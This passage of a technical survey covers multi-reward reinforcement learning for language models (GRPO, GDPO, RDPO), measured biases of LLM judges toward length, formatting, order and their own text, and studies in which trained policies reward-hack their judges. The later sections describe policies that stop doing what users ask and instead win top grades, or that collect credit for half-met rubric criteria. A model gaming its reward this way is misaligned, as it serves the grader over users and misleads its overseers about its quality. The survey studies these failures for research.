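Liu, Dong and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, either 0 or 1, measured whether the output had the required structure. The table shows averages over five runs on a standard function-calling test.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
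|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, a change that *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends because the division gives nearly unanimous groups unusually large advantages. With the smaller model, accuracy was 29.3% and the share of responses in the correct format fell to 0%. Within a group, dropping the division changes only the size of the update, so it can't correct an imbalance between the rewards.

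### The easy reward comes first

Some rewards are also much easier to earn than others, and normalisation doesn't change that. A policy can soon find shorter answers among its rollouts, while correct solutions to a hard problem may be rare. In the mathematics runs by Liu, Dong and colleagues, an answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped.

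GDPO recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO. On AIME, the hard math competition, this model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. Two larger models also did better with GDPO than with GRPO, but both methods left all three models less accurate on AIME than before training. However, the answers became much shorter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO.

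Halving the weight of the length reward, a seemingly obvious way to protect accuracy, did almost nothing to relax the length limit. The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried length weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 with the 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

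A gate worked better. The researchers paid the length point only for correct answers, so a short wrong answer earned nothing.

| 7-billion-parameter model on AIME | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

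GDPO with the gate was the only combination that beat the starting model's accuracy. The gate also made the weights work more predictably, and lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the share of long answers. But an AIME contest has only 30 problems, so the 4.4-point difference between the two gated runs amounts to a little over one problem.

On programming problems, the researchers combined the share of tests passed with a gated length reward and a reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO and GRPO passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO produced fewer errors on all four test sets and fewer answers over the length limit.

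None of these experiments used a chat task or an LLM judge. Their main rewards came from comparing answers with known solutions or from running code. A judge's scores are noisier than these rewards, which matters for a method that divides each reward by its spread.

### Does separate normalisation magnify a judge's noise?

Normalising each reward separately can change how much each one counts. Suppose the judge gives four answers 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, and only the first is too long, which loses it one point. If GRPO adds the two rewards with equal weight and normalises the sum, the first answer gets an advantage of −1.50 and the fourth gets +0.49. If each reward is normalised before they are added, the first gets −0.28 and the fourth gets −0.72. A difference of 0.02 in the judge's score, which may be pure noise, then outweighs a broken length limit.

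*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a general form of this for GRPO. For a given amount of reward noise, the minimum squared error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance within the group, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it. Ordinary GRPO has the same weakness when all the rollouts follow the rules and only the judge's scores differ. When the scores for a rule also vary, their large spread dilutes the judge's noise in the summed reward, but GDPO removes that protection.

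The damage this does depends on the judge's errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a judge may score the same response differently when only its presentation changes, and compares the size of such errors with the real differences in quality within a group. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the group is large. An answer one standard deviation better than average then gets a positive advantage about 84% of the time if the errors are as large as the real differences, and about 69% of the time if they are twice as large.

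Pass-or-fail rewards are much less vulnerable to this amplification. With eight rollouts, their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the scores are equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, compares them with a reward based on the share of 40 people who named an item. If one rollout contains an item that only one person named and the others contain none, that rollout can get the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with this kind of reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a length control, trained normally, so the researchers describe the amplification as a worst case.

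Length scores can have the same problem. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-calling model with a continuous length reward that ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among answers that earned some credit for accuracy. When all four answers in a group earned that credit, GDPO rescaled these small differences to the same spread as any other reward. Olaleye and colleagues suspect that this made GDPO's updates partly noise, but they didn't test this separately.

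One alternative is to divide by a deviation measured over many prompts. In a translation test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and deviation from a separate dataset and kept them fixed. This prevented the reward hacking almost as well as MO-GRPO, but they warn that the estimates can be wrong for other kinds of text. With a fixed deviation of 0.1 for the judge, the gap of 0.02 in the example above would become 0.2 instead of 2.4 and would be too small to outweigh the length rule.

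Another approach, GOPO, uses only the rank of each score. This limits the effect of an outlier, but it treats the gap between 0.71 and 0.69 the same as the gap between 0.9 and 0.2 if the two pairs hold the same ranks.

### Rewards that overlap

The variance-share formula assumes independent rewards, but rewards for chat often overlap. A thorough answer may get a high score from both a reward model and a rubric, so adding the two counts thoroughness twice. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the general rule that the variance of a sum includes the covariance of every pair of rewards. If two rewards each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their sum is $2 + 2\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$ the variance is 3, and a third of it comes from the overlap.

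In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to remove this double counting. They developed their method, RDPO, at the Chinese company Meituan for its LongCat-Flash model. One training run covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general writing. A program and a rubric scored the responses to instruction-following prompts, while a reward model, a rubric and a length rule scored the responses to writing prompts.

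RDPO first puts the rollouts in order for each reward, compresses large gaps between neighbouring scores, and places them on a normal curve. An outlier therefore can't take most of the update. The second step, called whitening, multiplies the vector of normalised rewards $A$ by a matrix that makes them uncorrelated:

$$W = \Sigma^{-1/2} A$$

where $\Sigma$ is a running estimate of the rewards' covariance. The method then adds the components of $W$ and normalises over the batch.

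For two rewards with equal variance and equal weight, whitening only multiplies their sum by $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$. This can give a task more or less influence within the batch, but it does not change the order of the answers to each prompt. Three of the four tasks used two rewards, so whitening could substantially change which answers the policy learned to prefer only in general writing, which used three.

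On a small model, RDPO improved instruction following but made creative writing worse. The scores for the last two tests come from Arena-Hard.

| Method | IFEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| RDPO | 83.6 | 14.4 | 21.5 |

On creative writing, each step of RDPO scored higher alone (27.5 for the first and 25.2 for the second) than the two did together. On the full-size LongCat-Flash, however, RDPO beat GRPO by 89.0 to 82.5 on creative writing and by 76.1 to 65.8 on hard prompts. Bai and colleagues didn't run GDPO at that scale, so the larger experiment can't show whether decorrelation improves on separate normalisation.

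With unequal weights, whitening can even reverse a reward. Olaleye and colleagues show that for two rewards with weights $a > b > 0$, the lighter one gets a negative effective weight when their correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the correlation threshold is 0.55. Training on grade-school mathematics exceeded it because a gate gave the format reward only for correct answers, which raised the correlation to about 0.98. Whitening then trained the policy to drop the requested format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. Gates are useful for setting priorities, but they also make the rewards more correlated, which makes whitening risky.

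### Independent comparisons with GDPO

Several research groups have used GDPO as a baseline, two of them with general prompts. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 user queries, each with three to five rubric criteria, and used the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. *GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In both studies, higher scores are better.

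| Study and policy | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of four chat and writing benchmarks | 54.77 | 55.62 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Average reward on three sets of prompts | 5.756 | 5.760 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Average reward on three sets of prompts | 5.425 | 5.600 |

GDPO is ahead in all three comparisons, but two of the margins are small. The first margin comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where GDPO scored 67.6 and GRPO 63.9, while the two methods were within half a point on the other three benchmarks. Both studies also evaluated the policies with the same models that supplied the training reward, so part of any gain could be reward hacking.

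How the judge compared rollouts mattered much more to Shen and colleagues' results. A method that compared them in pairs averaged 61.49, nearly 6 points above GDPO, while the rank-based method, GOPO, scored only 53.53. If the judge gives one overall grade and there are no other rewards, GDPO has no rewards to separate and offers little over GRPO. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) left out a comparison with GDPO for this reason, since its only other reward was for format.

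Liu, Liu and colleagues address the cancellation that GDPO does not remove. Their method skips a rollout if one reward gives it a positive advantage and another gives it a negative one. This raised the average reward to 5.808 for Llama and 5.703 for Qwen. In the vaccine example, the filter would skip A, which got a high score from the judge but a penalty from the length rule, as well as C and D. It would keep only B, because B scores above average on all three rewards.

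Outside chat, how GDPO compares with GRPO depends on the number of rewards. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' tool-calling tests, which averaged five runs, GDPO did no better than GRPO on any of the three models with two rewards, allowing for the variation between runs. With three rewards, it was ahead by 7.6 and 3.8 points on two models and level on the third. Olaleye and colleagues also found GDPO level with GRPO on new tool-calling problems with two rewards (0.474 against 0.479) and ahead with three (0.446 against 0.397). With four rewards, GDPO earned clearly more reward during training but did no better on new problems. On code, Hu and colleagues found the two methods within 0.2 points of each other for three model sizes, while GDPO led by 1.6 points for the largest.

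A trainer can also keep a weighted sum and tune the weights by experiment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, did this for a model that answers questions about videos, with rewards for format, accuracy and brevity. Doubling the weight on accuracy gave better results on all nine accuracy measures than GDPO with equal weights, although outputs were 3% to 21% longer. Changing the weights had a considerable effect in their experiments, but each setting needed a separate training run.

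## What do judges prefer in length, style and formatting?

A judge's score can contain a hidden reward for length or formatting, in addition to any reward from the rules. Suppose a judge gives an explanation of vaccines 0.7 as plain prose and 0.8 with a heading and three bullet points added. A policy trained on that score is rewarded for adding them, even if they don't help the reader. *Length bias* is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher when the content is equal, and *format bias* is the same tendency for answers with lists, bold type, headings or emojis. Researchers can test for both on a fixed set of answers before training a policy with the judge.

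### Pairs that differ in one feature

The most direct test is to have the judge compare two versions of the same answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected formatted answers to real chat prompts and removed a feature such as bold type. A judge unaffected by bold type should pick each version about half the time.

Length is harder to isolate because extra words usually add information. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses GPT-4o to expand an answer by about 50% with redundant phrasing and examples that restate earlier points, but no new facts. Some readers might still find an extra example useful.

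A rewrite can also change more than intended. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites so that both would reflect the rewriting model's tendencies.

Other tests check whether the feature can make a judge prefer a worse answer. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. They removed the feature from the better answer, added it to the worse one, and counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check that the better answer was still better after these edits, and dropped the pairs that failed, including about 40% of those for length. Judges with preferences similar to Gemini's may therefore look less biased than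 they are.

### Regression on ordinary answers

Regression estimates how much of each result is associated with length or formatting. It uses many votes on answers that models wrote normally, so researchers don't have to rewrite any answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression for the length correction in AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to 805 instructions. The regression estimates the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ as

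$$P = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\operatorname{std}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\ell$ the length of its answer, $\phi_m$ the effect of length and $d_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. If $\phi_m$ is 0.8 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, an even match becomes a 65% chance of winning. The corrected win rate sets the length term to zero and averages the rest.

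The uncorrected benchmark was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. Concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because some left out useful content. Across 38 models, the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

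Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the regression that ranks the models. If the models on the left and right have strengths $\beta_L$ and $\beta_R$, the probability that the left one wins is

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_L - \beta_R + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

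Each $z_k$ is the difference between the answers in one style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on the vote. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is relative to the combined length:

$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\ell_L - \ell_R}{\ell_L + \ell_R}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also controls for emojis and emotional tone.

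Because these votes come from people, the Arena's coefficients measure human preferences, not an LLM judge's. They also don't prove that length caused the votes. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, so the length coefficient can include the effect of the explanation. Li and his co-authors acknowledge this and propose randomized trials.

### Length

The audit by Zhou, Huang and colleagues covers several open-weight judges on general user requests. The table gives the share of initially correct verdicts that became wrong when the worse answer was longer, had more attractive formatting, or came first. The two Skywork models are reward models, which score one answer at a time, so the order of answers doesn't apply to them.

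| Judge | Longer | Better formatted | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2% | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | – |

An unstable judge also flips some verdicts at random, so not every flip is due to bias. Across all the biases in the study, Qwen3-8B's verdicts went from right to wrong 766 times and from wrong to right 303 times, which shows a clear bias toward the added features. For the newer Skywork model the counts were 288 and 243, a difference that could be due to chance.

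*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers to everyday requests and summarization tasks in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and the annotators chose it in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and annotators was close to zero when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, but 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. The answers were natural rather than edited to vary only in length, so the longer ones may also have differed in content.

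Averaging across judges also hides that some prefer longer answers and others shorter ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had judges compare 50 answers with padded versions almost three times as long, and scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All the judges usually chose a complete answer over one that Soumik had cut short, so the negative scores do not simply reflect a preference for brevity.

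Some newer reward models penalize length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. They paired a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordy correct one of about 480 words. An older model picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy, but several newer models picked it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Some of these newer models belong to the Skywork series, and Skywork models in the table sometimes switched to longer, worse answers. A length bias measured on mathematics may therefore not carry over to chat.

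Asking a judge to ignore length may not change much. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) added such an instruction to the prompts of four judges comparing answers to scientific questions, and 97% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. The agreement figures alone can't show whether the judges were not using length much in the first place or could not ignore it when asked.

### Lists, bold type and emojis

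Strong format preferences were already common in 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 pairs for each feature and counted a tie as half a win. The table shows how often the version with the feature won.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
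| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

The models' scores differed most on emojis, which FsfairX penalized heavily. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further to reduce several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold type than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists, so training against some biases can worsen another.

More recent models still prefer formatting. Soumik compared Markdown with plain prose that had the same content and averaged the results over both orders of presentation. On the same scale as for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10. Claude disliked padding but strongly preferred Markdown, so a team has to test a judge separately for length and formatting.

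Two people also compared 30 of these pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. With only 30 pairs, chance could explain the smallest gap between the judges and the people, but not the largest.

### Text like the judge's own

Judges may also favour text that they or related models wrote. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this *self-preference* using only criteria that an answer had failed. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own answers on these criteria by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. If the rates are 13% and 10%, the ratio is 1.3.

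On IFEval, where programs check the answers, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b both had a ratio of 1.30, though the 95% interval for gpt-oss-120b ran from 0.81 to 1.85. Self-preference was much stronger when the judge compared two answers than when it graded them against a rubric.

HealthBench is closer to chat, but its criteria are more subjective, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models as the reference. On this benchmark, gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 1.00 and Qwen3-235B 1.12, while Llama 4 Maverick judged its own failures more strictly (0.71). Total scores shifted by about 1 point out of 100 or less for all three, but each had a vote in the reference, which hides some of the bias. The small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 points too many. Self-preference was higher on criteria that describe faults and on those about communication.

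Much of this bias should cancel in GRPO, because all the rollouts for a prompt come from the same policy. The judge may still give extra reward to the rollouts that read most like its favoured style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to how closely an answer resembles a particular model's writing. Self-preference matters more when a team uses a judge from the policy's own family to compare the finished policy with other models.

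None of the audits of length, formatting and order described here includes gpt-oss-120b as a judge, although Liu and colleagues used it as their reference judge.

### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two answers may favour an answer because of its position. Mikhailov and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders. Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever answer came first both times in 45.7% of the pairs for which it gave two valid verdicts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 34.0%. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B were below 5%.

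A judge can be unreliable without favouring a position. Qwen3-32B showed almost no average preference for the first or second response, but only 68.1% of its verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped. Some of the changes may come from random sampling, because it judged each pair only once in each order.

Llama 3.3 70B clearly favoured the first answer when Mikhailov and colleagues had it compare two different answers, as a judge does in training. Soumik concluded that order bias is now negligible after every judge tested, including Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.04 or less for it. But that test used two identical answers and let the judge call a tie.

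### When is a preference a bias?

Readers often want headings in a long answer and numbered steps in a recipe, so a judge may be right to favor them. Researchers use different standards for when such a preference counts as bias.

Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased judge to have no preference between versions of an answer that differ only in format. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect it to prefer a given feature as often as people do. Fein and colleagues accept some preference about length, provided it doesn't make a wrong answer beat a correct one.

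Comparing judges' choices with human preferences, instead of with an even split, can reverse which bias looks larger. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, which is a severe bias if the right figure is 50%. But people preferred lists about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The models preferred the wordier version in only 60.1% of pairs, yet they disagreed with people much more often about length than about lists. They disagreed most about vague answers and those full of jargon, contradicting the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

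Human ratings can show that a judge disagrees with a particular group of people, but not that the group is right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. The raters sometimes preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes, so a judge that matched their ratings perfectly would also favor some factually wrong answers.

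Bharadwaj's crowd workers liked lists about as much as the reward models did, while Soumik's two annotators were close to indifferent about Markdown. The two studies used different people, questions and formatting, so neither gives a general rate at which people prefer structure. Comparing a response that has one list with a response that has none also doesn't show how many lists are too many.

A judge's preference can also be reasonable on ordinary answers but make a poor reward. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues report that developers could then exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Adding a list is easier than improving an explanation, so training can magnify even a preference that people share.

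### Where the preferences come from

Some of the bias comes from the preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which was used to train all four of their reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The structured answers may also have been better in other ways, but a reward model can learn to treat the list itself as a sign of quality.

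The researchers conclude that reward models exaggerate such patterns, but their test makes some exaggeration inevitable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the list version 0.64 higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers. The test counts only which score is higher, so the list would win 100% of the time. The small difference can still matter in training because GRPO normalises rewards.

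Very little biased data is enough to make a reward model favour bold type or lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with either feature from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold in 57.5% of test pairs and lists in 51.0%. Adding examples that favoured bold, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised the figure for bold to 88.0%. The same share of examples that favoured lists raised the figure for lists to 77.5%.

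Language models often supply the preference labels too, and Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that the models' language habits then carry over into the reward. Shared sources of this kind may explain why different judges make the same mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges and found that the five best agreed with one another more than with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. In most of those cases, the annotator saw a tie, while the judges all preferred the same answer.

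Further training as a judge can make the problem worse or better. Auto-J-13B, an older model trained specifically to judge, switched to the worse answer in 73.8% of Zhou, Huang and colleagues' length tests. But of the two Skywork reward models in the table, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, the newer one, trained on more and better-filtered preference data, was less than half as sensitive to formatting as the older one.

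Judges' preferences also depend on the grading instructions. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, than in the others they examined. They suggest this is because GPT-4 had to score helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following separately instead of giving one general verdict. The judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer answers more than people did, by 6.5 points when judging which answer sounded more natural but by only 1.4 points when judging which one did what the user asked.

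Rubrics can reward length without mentioning it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that in the medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues, criteria that require something to be present carry 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt tend to meet more of these criteria, but length has no such link with meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. Even a judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will therefore favour longer answers.

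A criterion such as "is well organised" probably has a similar effect on formatting, because it doesn't define good organisation, and headings and bullet points are the most visible signs of it. "Gives the steps in the order the reader needs them" describes the same quality, and plain prose can meet that criterion as well as formatted text can.

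## What does an assistant learn when it is trained against a judge?

Audits on fixed answers measure what a judge prefers, but only a training run shows which of those preferences a policy will learn to satisfy and to what extent.

A judge's score can rise without the answers getting better for two reasons. The judge may misapply its criteria, for example by passing a vaccine explanation that leaves "antibodies" unexplained. Or it may apply them correctly, but the criteria may be incomplete. The vaccine rubric from earlier has no criterion for accuracy, so an answer that describes a vaccine as a medicine for killing germs could get full marks. A more accurate judge would help only with the first problem.

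### Judges of different sizes

Liu and colleagues ran the study closest to ordinary chat. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers to general user requests, and they trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges reasoned before grading, and others graded immediately. Each judge then supplied the whole reward, with no length or formatting rule, for small policies built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 4B. They trained the policies for up to 1,200 steps and tracked progress using the reference judge's grades on 1,000 separate prompts.

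Every policy trained with a judge that did not reason ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually got the top grade of 9 from the training judge, while their grades from the reference judge fell. With larger judges, the reference grades peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

A KL penalty didn't stop the Llama policy from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. They also had the reference judge write a rubric for each prompt, and gave these rubrics to the 14-billion-parameter judge during its training and when it graded the policy. This improved the smaller judge's agreement with the reference, but the policy still learned to exploit the smaller judge.

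The reasoning judges gave more varied results. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference on fixed answers (100 is perfect) and how the reference rated the policies trained against that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Severe reward hacking |
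| 8B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated the reference's medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but short of the best |
| 4B, imitated its long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high scores |
| 8B, imitated its long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high scores |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers barely predicted the outcome of training against it. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to severe hacking, and the one with the lowest led to very high scores. Judge size still mattered somewhat, because policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge got worse during training, though less badly than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

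The very high scores were misleading. The reference judge's grades rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. The researchers read about 100 answers from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write consistently in a way that won high grades instead. The grading instructions already included a warning against answers crafted to score well, and stronger warnings did not help the reference judge.

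The same policy did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers to a different set of prompts. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to the 92.4% and 86.8% of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model. These figures include the benchmark's correction for length and formatting, which evidently does not stop this kind of answer from scoring well. The policies built on the two Qwen models did not do as well.

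The exploit worked on the reference judge even though the training judge was a different model. A plausible reason is that the training judge had learned to imitate the reference's reasoning and acquired its weaknesses too. The judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone were not trained on that reasoning, and what their policies learned did not work on the reference. But shared reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the exploit also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in training.

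Reasoning judges did not prevent reward hacking, but people discovered this only by reading the answers. Anyone looking at the scores alone would naturally have concluded that the judges did prevent it.

### Credit that an answer did not earn

Judge errors are much easier to locate with a rubric than with a single grade, because the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics to track judge errors during training on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and, in separate runs, with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

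Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. They then measured how much of this new credit the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the newly credited criteria have weights of 3, 3 and 1, and the panel unanimously rejects only one of the weight-3 criteria, the rate is 3/7, or 43%.

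| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of what the weak judge counted as new progress was not progress according to the panel. With the strong judge, this rate showed no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

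Group normalisation helps explain why a judge's mistakes have such a large effect. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers to the vaccine question, none of them explains "antibodies", and the judge wrongly passes two. Those two get a reward of 0.9 and the other fourteen get 0.6. The advantages are +2.65 for the two that passed and −0.38 for the rest, so the policy learns to write more like the answers the judge wrongly passed. If the judge passes only one of the 16, that answer's advantage is +3.87, so each mistake has more influence on the update when mistakes are rare.

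The policy still improved when trained with the weak judge. The panel's rubric score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. A weak judge can therefore be useful for part of a run, but its own score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

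The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in all 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For the vaccine question, the judge might accept an answer that mentions antibodies when the criterion also asks where they come from.
- In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had only implied or had left out.
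- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the exact claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy mostly hacked its judge by getting credit for half-met requirements more and more often, without needing an elaborate trick like the one in Liu and colleagues' study. Criteria that test one idea each, as Rezaei and colleagues recommend, should reduce the first kind of error.

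### Planting a bias on purpose

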